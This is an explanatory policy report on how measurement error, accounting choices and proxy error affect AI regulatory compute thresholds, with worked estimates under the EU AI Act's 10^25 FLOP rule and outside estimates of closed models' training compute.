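# How measurement error in compute and capability data undermines AI policy thresholds

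## What a threshold needs from its data

A threshold in AI policy places duties on a developer once a measured quantity passes a fixed value. The developer must typically notify a regulator and test the model for dangerous abilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more regulatory scrutiny to whoever surpasses a set value of a quantity of interest.

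Lawmakers used thresholds long before AI. In the United States, a bank with $250 billion or more in total assets counts as "systemically important" and gets closer attention from the Federal Reserve. A bank's total assets come from audited accounts, but the figures used for AI rules often come from people who have never seen the developer's records. Even people who have seen them may disagree about what belongs in the total.

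### Compute and capability

Most AI thresholds so far use training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, under a stated rule for which operations count. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. FLOP/s, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an NVIDIA A100, a processor common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would therefore take about 53,000 of them. In practice it would take two or three times as many, because large training runs typically achieve only 30 to 50 percent of peak speed, according to *Estimation*, the documentation for a public database of AI models run by the research group Epoch AI.

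The two best-known compute thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. US Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the same figure now appears in state law.

Heim and Koessler give largely practical reasons for a legislator worried about danger to count operations. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, a pattern known as a scaling law. A developer can calculate the figure cheaply and estimate it before training begins. Developers that cut compute to stay under the threshold generally end up with a less capable model, and small firms stay out of scope because they cannot afford such large training runs. These reasons do not make compute a measure of risk, and Heim and Koessler propose it only as an initial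 filter, with tests of the model's abilities to determine which safeguards it needs.

Capability scores relate more closely than training compute to the risks a safety rule addresses. If the concern is cyberattacks, a test of how well a model finds software vulnerabilities is more relevant than a count of the operations used to train it. But Bommasani and colleagues observe that the score is not available until the model exists, which is too late for a duty about how to handle training data, and that people disagree over which tests to trust. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks, whereas regulators have used training compute as a proxy.

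In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on another measure, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's own loss curve and a list of drawbacks.

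### Kinds of error

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU's compute threshold rests on several assumptions, including that someone can reliably measure or report training compute and that the threshold separates high-risk systems from lower-risk ones. Either assumption can fail without the other, and much confusion about thresholds comes from treating these failures as the same problem.

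Measurement error is the gap between a quantity's recorded value and its true value. Part of it is random error, which scatters around the truth. One of Epoch AI's methods infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. To test it, Epoch AI withheld known compute figures in turn and estimated them from the remaining data. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method overestimated DeepSeek-V2's compute at 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24, and underestimated the largest Llama 3 model's at 2.6 × 10^25, when the true figure was 3.8 × 10^25. Such errors partly cancel over many models, which helps forecasters somewhat but doesn't help the developer of a particular model.

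A measurement method is biased if it tends to err in the same direction each time, so a single high guess is not evidence of bias. Vladimir Nesov, for example, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4.x models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. Commenting on the disclosure under a forum post by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov concluded that several of the Opus 4.x models were probably below that level. Epoch AI declined to infer the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its benchmark scores because the model was newer than the others it had treated that way. Algorithms had improved in the meantime, so the model had probably needed less compute than its scores would suggest. Averaging over more new models would not remove this kind of error.

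People can also disagree about what to count, even when the measurements are accurate. For example, developers often train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, which is called distillation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting the teacher's training compute towards the student's total. The European Commission's draft guidance also counted it, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, left it out. If training took 6 × 10^24 FLOP for the student and 8 × 10^24 for the teacher, the student's total would be 6 × 10^24 without the teacher's compute and 1.4 × 10^25 with it. The EU's threshold lies between these totals.

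Finally, there is proxy error, where a correctly measured quantity fails to track what the rule is meant to govern. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, accounted for much of the difference. Pretraining loss does not depend on that stage, so a limit on loss would have treated the two models alike however precisely OpenAI had measured it. Pretraining compute has a similar weakness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it as its example of a proxy going wrong, because reinforcement learning and the computing power used to run a model have both grown in importance. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the existing compute thresholds attach no duty to the computing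 power used to run a model.

### The chance of landing on the wrong side

A model is misclassified when it falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The error is a false positive if the rule wrongly covers the model and a false negative if the rule wrongly misses it. One can work out how likely measurement error is to cause misclassification.

Errors in compute estimates are multiplicative: people are wrong by a factor of two or ten. It is therefore natural to work in base-10 logarithms, where a factor becomes a distance and 10^25 and 10^26 lie exactly one unit apart. Let C be the model's true compute and T the legal limit. Assume that the logarithm of the estimate equals log C, plus a bias b, plus a random error that follows a bell curve (the normal distribution) with mean zero and standard deviation s. Then

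P(estimate above T) = Φ((log C − log T + b) / s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. Φ(0) is one half, and Φ falls towards zero as x becomes more negative. If C is below T, the formula gives the chance of a false positive. If C is above T, one minus the result is the chance of a false negative.

A realistic value for s comes from Epoch AI, which grades the figures in its database by confidence. In the best grade, the 90 percent interval extends a factor of 3 either way; in the next it extends a factor of 10, and in the worst a factor of 31. Since 90 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, a factor of 3 corresponds to s = log 3 / 1.645, or about 0.29. The other two grades give about 0.61 and 0.91. (Strictly, these intervals describe where the truth may lie given an estimate, and the formula needs the reverse. The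 two agree if true values are spread fairly evenly, on the logarithmic scale, around the line.)

If a model's true compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the limit of 10^26, and the estimate is of the best grade and unbiased, the distance log C − log T is −0.30. Dividing by 0.29 gives about −1.04, and Φ(−1.04) is about 0.15. A model with half the threshold compute therefore has a 15 percent chance of appearing to exceed the threshold. If the estimator is biased upwards by a factor of two, b = 0.30 cancels the distance, so the numerator is zero and the chance of a false positive rises to 50 percent.

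The same calculation for other models, with the limit still at 10^26, shows how quickly the risk changes with distance:

| True compute (FLOP) | Chance that the estimate exceeds 10^26: 90% within a factor of 3 | 90% within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 3, with a twofold upward bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^25 | under 0.1% | 5% | 1% |
| 3 × 10^25 | 4% | 19% | 22% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 15% | 31% | 50% |
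| 8 × 10^25 | 37% | 44% | 76% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 85% | 69% | 98% |

The model in the last row is over the line, and the chance of wrongly missing it is 15 percent with the better estimate and 31 percent with the worse one. More random error raises both the risk of missing models above the line and the risk of wrongly flagging models below it. An upward bias lowers the chance of missing this model to 2 percent but makes models below the line more likely to be wrongly flagged. Whoever chooses the value that triggers action has to weigh the harm from each mistake.

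The formula does not fully capture two of the four problems. A dispute over what to count changes C itself, and acts like a bias if an outside estimator follows one rule and the law another. The formula also omits proxy error. Even if b and s are zero and every model falls on its legally correct side of the threshold, a dangerous model that needed little compute will fall below it.

### How many models lie near the line

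The number of mistakes a regulator will face depends largely on how close models are to the limit, so a 15 percent chance of error is a poor guide to it. At a limit of 10^26, ten models at 5 × 10^25 would produce one or two false positives in total, while ten models at 10^25 with the same estimation error would almost certainly produce none.

If models are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale, with n of them for each factor of ten in compute, summing the formula over all models below the threshold gives about 0.4 × n × s false positives. If the estimates are unbiased, there are as many false negatives. The number of mistakes therefore grows in proportion to both the error and the number of models near the threshold. A threshold that worked tolerably with three models near it may work badly with thirty, even if the estimates are no less accurate.

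By about the middle of 2025, many models were already close to the 10^25 line. Epoch AI then listed 33 models that it believed to be at or above the line, and another 22 that it thought were below but could not confidently rule out. It gave compute figures for 25 of the 33, and 14 of those figures were no higher than 3 × 10^25. Inflection-2.5 was among the 33 because of a single assumption. Its developer said it had used 40 percent of the compute of GPT-4, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, just under the line. But the model outperformed its predecessor, Inflection-2, for which the developer had reported 1.0 × 10^25, so Epoch AI assumed that the newer model had used at least as much.

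The same may happen at 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast a median of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 (interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). Epoch AI projected tens to hundreds above 10^26 by 2030. If the 2028 medians are right, about 84 models would lie between the two thresholds. If models were similarly crowded just above 10^26, estimates of the best grade would wrongly cover about ten models and miss about ten others. With a twofold upward bias, they would wrongly cover about 27 and miss two. These figures are rough and perhaps too high, because the 2028 forecast extrapolated past trends and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that a model can reach the frontier with less compute than outsiders had supposed.

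### Who holds which number

How much of this matters depends on who is classifying the model. A developer knows which chips it used, how long it used them, and the size of the model and its training data, so for the developer s is usually close to zero. But Casper and colleagues note that a firm that queries another company's closed model often doesn't know how much compute those queries used and must estimate it. The developer's main remaining problem is deciding what to count.

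The law relies heavily on these private records. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider must notify the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that all three jurisdictions it examines rely on self-reported figures in the same way, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. A precise number is less useful when the party reporting it has a stake in the result. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let firms decide for themselves whether they were in scope, which led to widespread "null compliance".

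Nearly everyone else works from estimates. Forecasters use them to predict how many models a law will cover, and outside checkers use them to judge whether a firm that reported nothing should have reported. Laboratories rarely share the underlying data, as Kaplan acknowledges. Cloud companies that rent out the chips could in principle verify a developer's compute figure. Capability scores are easier to check, since an outsider with access to the model can rerun the test.

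Legislators depend on estimates too, but earlier, when they choose T. Heim explains that someone who sets a limit of 10^25 has judged that models like GPT-4 ought to fall under the rule. OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute. Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10^25 from second-hand reports, and its documentation gives this estimate as an example of its least certain grade, with an uncertainty of a factor of 31 in either direction.

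## The EU's 10^25 line and how training compute is counted

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to general-purpose models (those that can competently perform a wide range of tasks) with systemic risk. Article 51 classifies a model this way if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act uses training compute as evidence of high-impact capabilities rather than as the legal test itself, presuming that any model with cumulative training compute greater than 10^25 FLOP has them.

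The threshold therefore determines who bears the burden of proof. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, must show that a model above the threshold does not belong in the class, while the Commission must show that a model below it does.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. The Commission will base its enforcement on its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), though they are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, because they have to allocate the chips by then anyway. A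 provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the total, because later training adds to it and can push a model over the threshold even after release.

The provider may contest the presumption when it notifies the European Commission. It carries the burden of proof, and the Commission asks for evidence of capability, such as achieved or forecast benchmark scores. Safeguards don't help its case, because in the Commission's view a model still poses a risk even if the provider has mitigated it. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

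The standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, but the 10^25 threshold stays the same, so a growing number of providers above it can argue that their models are well behind the frontier. When the Commission judges such an argument, it will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. An inflated count can therefore bring a model into scope and also weaken the provider's case for removing it.

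The Commission can use Annex XIII of the Act to designate models that the presumption misses. The annex lists the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size and quality of the training data, and the training compute, which the Commission may infer from cost, time or energy use. It also lists the model's types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy and reach. The Act presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. In its advice on AI agents, the Commission notes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

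The Commission may also designate a model that crossed the line if its provider failed to notify. The fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the Commission's AI Office was to begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2.

### Pressure to move the line

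In March 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted that the 10^25 threshold would require the EU to regulate far more companies than it had anticipated. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, he estimated that the chip time for a 10^25 run would cost about $10 million, including an extra 50% for bugs and failures. A 10^26 run would cost about $104 million.

Two years later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note had listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and work on the systemic-risk criteria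 among the items to set aside.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the only amendment to the Act that year, left the threshold unchanged. It has been in force since 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, but did not amend Articles 51 and 52 or Annex XIII. It also restated how the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. The Commission adopts a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and the European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months.

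*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises a proposal by Erben and colleagues, who recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically. The Commission's Joint Research Centre has assembled a pool of experts to advise on which models belong in the class, and the Commission took their input into account in the 2025 guidelines.

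The Commission also uses training compute as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose, and it has already raised that threshold by a factor of ten. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the consultation draft with the final guidelines, gives the draft figure as 10^22 FLOP. The final figure is 10^23. The Commission explains in a footnote that several models behind the lower figure came from academic groups and non-profits, which it came to regard as unrepresentative. The threshold therefore changed because the Commission chose a different sample of models, without anyone remeasuring the original ones.

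### What goes into the total

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For the 10^23 test, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 test, it counts cumulative compute, which as a general rule means all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the main run on a large body of data), fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by a model).

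The European Commission then lists compute that a provider may leave out:

- tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- research that improved the model only through what people learned from it;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- the training of a teacher model used in distillation;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
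- the repetition of calculations to save memory.

It warns that this list may change as the technology does. No formal standard supports the list either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies for any standards on general-purpose models.

### Counting from the model's design

The first of the two methods that the Commission describes starts from the model itself. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, when the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to adjust each parameter, which costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

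C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Meta has published enough figures to calculate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it released in 2024. Meta's technical paper gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The count is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's reported total. Meta's model card rounds the training data to 15 trillion tokens, which would lower the count by only 4 percent.

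The formula holds only for large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. The European Commission treats a model as large if it has significantly more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens it reads at once. Any model with a billion parameters passes this test, since a twelfth of even a million tokens is about 83,000. The scaling-law paper that the Commission cites for the formula instead compares that twelfth with the width of the model's layers, which is typically in the thousands, so a model that reads long inputs can fail the test. The formula can therefore underestimate the compute for a model trained heavily on very long documents, even though the guidelines appear to allow its use.

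### Counting from the chips

The second method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the average share of that speed the chips achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

Meta's model card reports 30.84 million hours on H100 chips for the 405B model. Multiplied by 3,600, that is 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds, which gives N × L in one step. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format that Meta used. At full speed, the chips would have performed 1.10 × 10^26 operations. The answer then depends on utilisation:

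| Inputs for Llama 3.1 405B | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours, 38% utilisation (lowest that Meta reports) | 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours, 43% utilisation (highest that Meta reports) | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours, 50% utilisation (the Commission's assumption in its examples) | 5.5 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours, 40% utilisation, 8-bit peak speed used by mistake | 8.8 × 10^25 |
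| Chip-hours, 40% utilisation, headline 8-bit speed used by mistake | 1.8 × 10^26 |

With Meta's own utilisation figures, the hardware method gives an estimate 10 to 25 percent higher than the first method does. The two would agree at a utilisation of about 35 percent. The most likely reason for the gap is that Meta measured utilisation while training was running normally, whereas the chip-hours also include time when the chips were waiting or recovering from a fault. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of pre-training. The Commission defines U as an average over the whole duration of use, so the provider should count idle time as zero utilisation, and a figure measured only while training is running normally is too high.

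All of these estimates for Llama 3.1 405B are far above 10^25, so the choice of method doesn't affect its status under the Act. The choice would matter for a smaller model that the formula puts at 8 × 10^24. With the same proportional gap between the formula and the 50 percent assumption, the hardware method would give 1.2 × 10^25.

The last two rows of the table reflect a mistake that Clark describes. The H100's data sheet advertises 3,958 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 8-bit numbers, but that figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros and is generally not useful in training. The relevant 8-bit speed is half the advertised figure, which Clark notes is not stated in the data sheet. The 16-bit speed is half of that. Someone who used the advertised figure to estimate the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B would put the model above the American threshold of 10^26 as well as the EU's 10^25.

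### The 30 percent margin

A provider may use any method to estimate training compute, as long as the result is, in its best judgement, "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate". The European Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, particularly before training is complete. The provider must document its assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

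The wording applies the margin to the estimate, not to the threshold. A provider can report 8 × 10^24 and meet the standard even if the true figure is as high as 1.04 × 10^25. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true value could be on either side of the threshold. The Commission asks providers just below the threshold only to keep monitoring; they need not notify as a precaution. It does not excuse providers just above the threshold.

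The guidelines also don't specify how likely the true value is to fall within the margin. If 30 percent is read as the upper end of a 90 percent interval, the standard deviation s from the earlier formula is about 0.07, compared with 0.29 for Epoch AI's best-graded figures. A model with half the threshold compute would then almost never appear above the line, and one at 8 × 10^24 would do so about 8 percent of the time. This is much more accurate than estimates made without company records, but providers can easily miss the 30 percent margin. For Llama 3.1 405B, the chip-hours and a utilisation of 50 percent give 5.5 × 10^25, and Meta's reported figure of 3.8 × 10^25 is slightly more than 30 percent below that.

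The Commission probably overstates the training compute of one language model in its own list of examples. The model has a billion parameters and used 370,000 hours on H100s, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50 percent utilisation. By the method based on parameters and tokens, the model would need to train on about 108 trillion tokens to reach that total, three times the highest count the Commission gives for any other model in the list. Utilisation was probably far below 50 percent. If the model had trained on 12 trillion tokens, as another in the list did, its total would be about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

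### Number formats and sparse models

Computers can store a model's numbers with more or fewer bits, and arithmetic with fewer bits is faster. The European Commission counts every operation equally regardless of format, so switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower a developer's compute count, although each operation takes less time and money. In the hardware method, the provider has to use the value of H (the chip's peak operations per second) that matches the format. Many runs mix formats, and the guidelines explain how to average H over different types of chip but not over different formats on the same chip.

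The error can be larger for sparse models, also called mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their parts. DeepSeek-V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP with the 21 billion active parameters and 1.1 × 10^25 with all 236 billion, which is above the EU's line. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it limits the formula to dense models, for which that definition is correct. Anyone who applies this definition to a sparse model will overestimate its compute by the ratio of total to active parameters, a factor of eleven here. The provider of a sparse model has to count the operations that each pass uses.

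### Repeated and failed work

To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the compute from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The Commission lets providers exclude the repeated operations from their totals, but a count based on chip utilisation may include them. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations under the guidelines would then be recorded at 1.07 × 10^25.

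Failed runs raise a similar problem. If a developer abandons a run and keeps only the lessons, the compute falls under the exclusion for what people learned. The guidelines are less clear about a run that crashes and resumes from a saved copy. Work done between the last save and the crash did not contribute to the final model, so the general rule suggests leaving it out, but the chip records still include it. With Clark's 50% allowance for bugs and failures, a model that needed 7 × 10^24 FLOP of useful work would show 1.05 × 10^25 in those records.

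### Synthetic data and distillation

Generating text takes only forward passes, so it uses about two operations per parameter per token. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate text for training if that text is not publicly accessible, including text the developer later discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward the total.

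Generating synthetic data can easily take more compute than training on it. Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens were generated by a 405-billion-parameter model, and the developer kept one sample in ten. Generating all ten trillion tokens, including the discarded ones, took 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the developer must notify the Commission. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, the developer could leave out the compute used to generate it, and the total would be 4.2 × 10^24. The Commission allows this because public synthetic text may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. As worded, though, the exclusion appears to let a developer bring its model below the 10^25 line by publishing a dataset.

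The Commission reversed its draft position on distillation. The final guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher, even when the teacher is an earlier form of the same model. In the earlier example of a 6 × 10^24 student and an 8 × 10^24 teacher, the student now stays below the line unless the teacher used more than 4 × 10^24 to generate its training material. By contrast, a developer that merges two 6 × 10^24 models by averaging their parameters must add their compute together, which gives 1.2 × 10^25.

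Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary, gives a different reading of the rule on distillation, in which the compute of the original model still counts and a smaller version remains a general-purpose model if the larger one was. The guidelines partly support this. They mention distillation as one reason it is hard to say where one model ends and another begins, and they treat everything a provider develops from a large pre-training run as the same model. If a company distils its own 3 × 10^25 FLOP model into a small one, the small model could be a new model below the line or a version of one already above it. Treating it as a new model fits the list of exclusions better, but the Commission's guidelines allow either reading.

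### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the compute used to update the model's parameters clearly counts, while the compute used to train a separate reward model does not. The guidelines do not mention the compute used to generate the model's attempts at tasks during training. The general rule covers anything that contributed to capability, and these attempts closely resemble synthetic data that the developer keeps private, so a cautious provider would count the compute for all of them, including those it discarded.

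A hypothetical dense model with 100 billion parameters uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train on 15 trillion tokens. In reinforcement learning it generates 4 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer uses 1 trillion of them to update the parameters. The updates add 6 × 10^23 FLOP and generating the attempts adds 8 × 10^23. Counting the generation raises the total from 9.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU's 10^25 line. As developers put more of their compute into reinforcement learning, whether more models cross the line will depend on whether generation is counted.

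### Models that someone else modifies

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. The European Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model only if the change is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, a company that counts as the provider also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models.

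A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP by Meta's count, or 1.8 × 10^25 if the total is estimated from chip-hours at 50 percent utilisation. A company that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A modification using 5 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore make a company the provider if Meta had kept its figures secret, but not when they are public. The Commission expects few modifications to reach even the lower figure at present and describes the test as primarily forward-looking.

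The test also leaves a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another trains it further with 2.9 × 10^24. The total is 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP, but the first company used less than 10^25 and the second used less than a third of the original compute. Under the indicative test, neither has to notify, although a single company that did all the same training would.

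## Outside estimates of secret training runs

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to recalculate its training compute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI seldom do that for their leading models, so outsiders start from whatever they can find, such as the size of a data centre or a chief executive's remark about cost. Epoch AI's database is the usual place to look up the resulting estimates. Where Epoch AI knows a model's parameter count and the amount of training data, it prefers to calculate the number of operations from those, because an estimate from hardware typically needs an assumption about utilisation. For a secret model, it usually has to use a less direct method.

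### Working back from chips, money and prices

An analyst can estimate how many chips a data centre can run from its power capacity. Epoch AI assumes that a server draws 1.82 times as much power as the chips inside it, and that cooling and other overheads add about 8 percent. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so each one needs about 1.4 kilowatts, and a 150-megawatt data centre could run about 109,000 of them. If they all trained one model for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, that model would have used 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Utilisation usually ranges from 30 to 50 percent, which would put the total between 2.5 and 4.2 × 10^26. The share of chips that worked on the model matters more. If only a quarter of them did, the total at 40 percent utilisation would be 8.4 × 10^25, below the 10^26 threshold.

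Training cost is a cruder guide to compute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $20 million to $50 million, it would buy 2 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP at Jack Clark's 2024 price of about $10 million for 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI thinks the model's training likely used 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The price of using a model is a rough guide to its size, because larger models cost more to serve. An analyst subtracts a guess at the company's profit margin from the price per token, then divides the remainder by the price of chip time to get the chip time used per token. Multiplying that by the chip's speed and utilisation gives the number of operations per token, and dividing by two gives the number of active parameters, since each one requires two operations per token. Vladimir Nesov, who posts such estimates on the forum LessWrong, instead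 estimates prices from hardware costs in *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*. By his figures, halving the price of one hypothetical future model would cut its gross margin from 70 percent to 40 percent. So an analyst who sees only the price can't tell a model with a 70 percent margin from one that costs twice as much to run and has a 40 percent margin.

To get from size to training compute, the analyst must also guess how much text the model trained on. The common shortcut is to assume a fixed number of training tokens, r, for each active parameter. With P now standing for active parameters, the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D becomes

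C ≈ 6 × r × P²

Any error in the estimated model size is therefore squared in the estimate of training compute. If the analyst mistakes a 40 percent margin for a 70 percent one, they will estimate half the model's true size and a quarter of its true training compute.

Outsiders can estimate a model's maximum size from how fast it generates text, because the chips have to read every active parameter from memory to produce each token. Eight H100s can together read about 27 trillion bytes a second. If they serve a single user at 100 tokens a second, the model can have at most about 270 billion active parameters at one byte each. In practice the model could be larger, because the company may spread it over more chips or have a small model draft text for the large one to check.

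Finally, an analyst can estimate a secret model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes models whose compute it knows and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the secret model's score, and combines the result with anything it knows about the developer's chips. This works only if the secret model turns compute into ability about as efficiently as the models used to fit the curve. When estimating compute for the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI therefore fitted its curves only to models at least roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

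### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Each record in the database has one of three grades, which correspond to the 90 percent intervals used earlier:

| Grade | 90% interval, either way | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | The developer reported the details, or the analyst had to assume only the utilisation |
| Likely | factor of 10 | A further detail is missing, such as the number format |
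| Speculative | factor of 31 | The analyst has only credible ranges for training time and hardware |

One missing detail can lower the grade. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, says it was trained for a week on one V100 chip but doesn't give the number format. The format could change the compute estimate by a factor of four, so the record is graded only "Likely". Because the grade describes the least certain of a record's compute, parameter count and dataset size, it sometimes overstates the doubt about compute.

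Epoch AI also counts compute differently from the EU. Its total includes the compute used to train any pretrained model that a developer built on, but it records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. The EU's rules include fine-tuning in the total, so an estimate that is accurate by Epoch AI's rule can still be too low for a European regulator.

The entry for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, is based on a series of guesses. Epoch AI started with its range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supposed that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version, and reasoned that the larger Opus 4 had probably taken between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It recorded 1.5 × 10^26 and marked the figure speculative. Taken literally, that grade means the true value could be anywhere from about 5 × 10^24, half the EU's limit, to almost 5 × 10^27. Even the narrower range has 10^26 in the middle. If the figure for 3.5 Sonnet is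 wrong, those for both later models are probably wrong in the same direction, so averaging the figures would remove little of the error.

### Three estimates that moved

In early 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10^26 FLOP model. Anthropic then contacted him, and in a correction that Willison (2025) reproduces, he wrote that the company had told him the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. From comments like these, Epoch AI estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Mollick's figure was about three times Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic also told him that its future models would be much bigger, which gave outsiders a reason to estimate well above 10^26 FLOP for the next ones.

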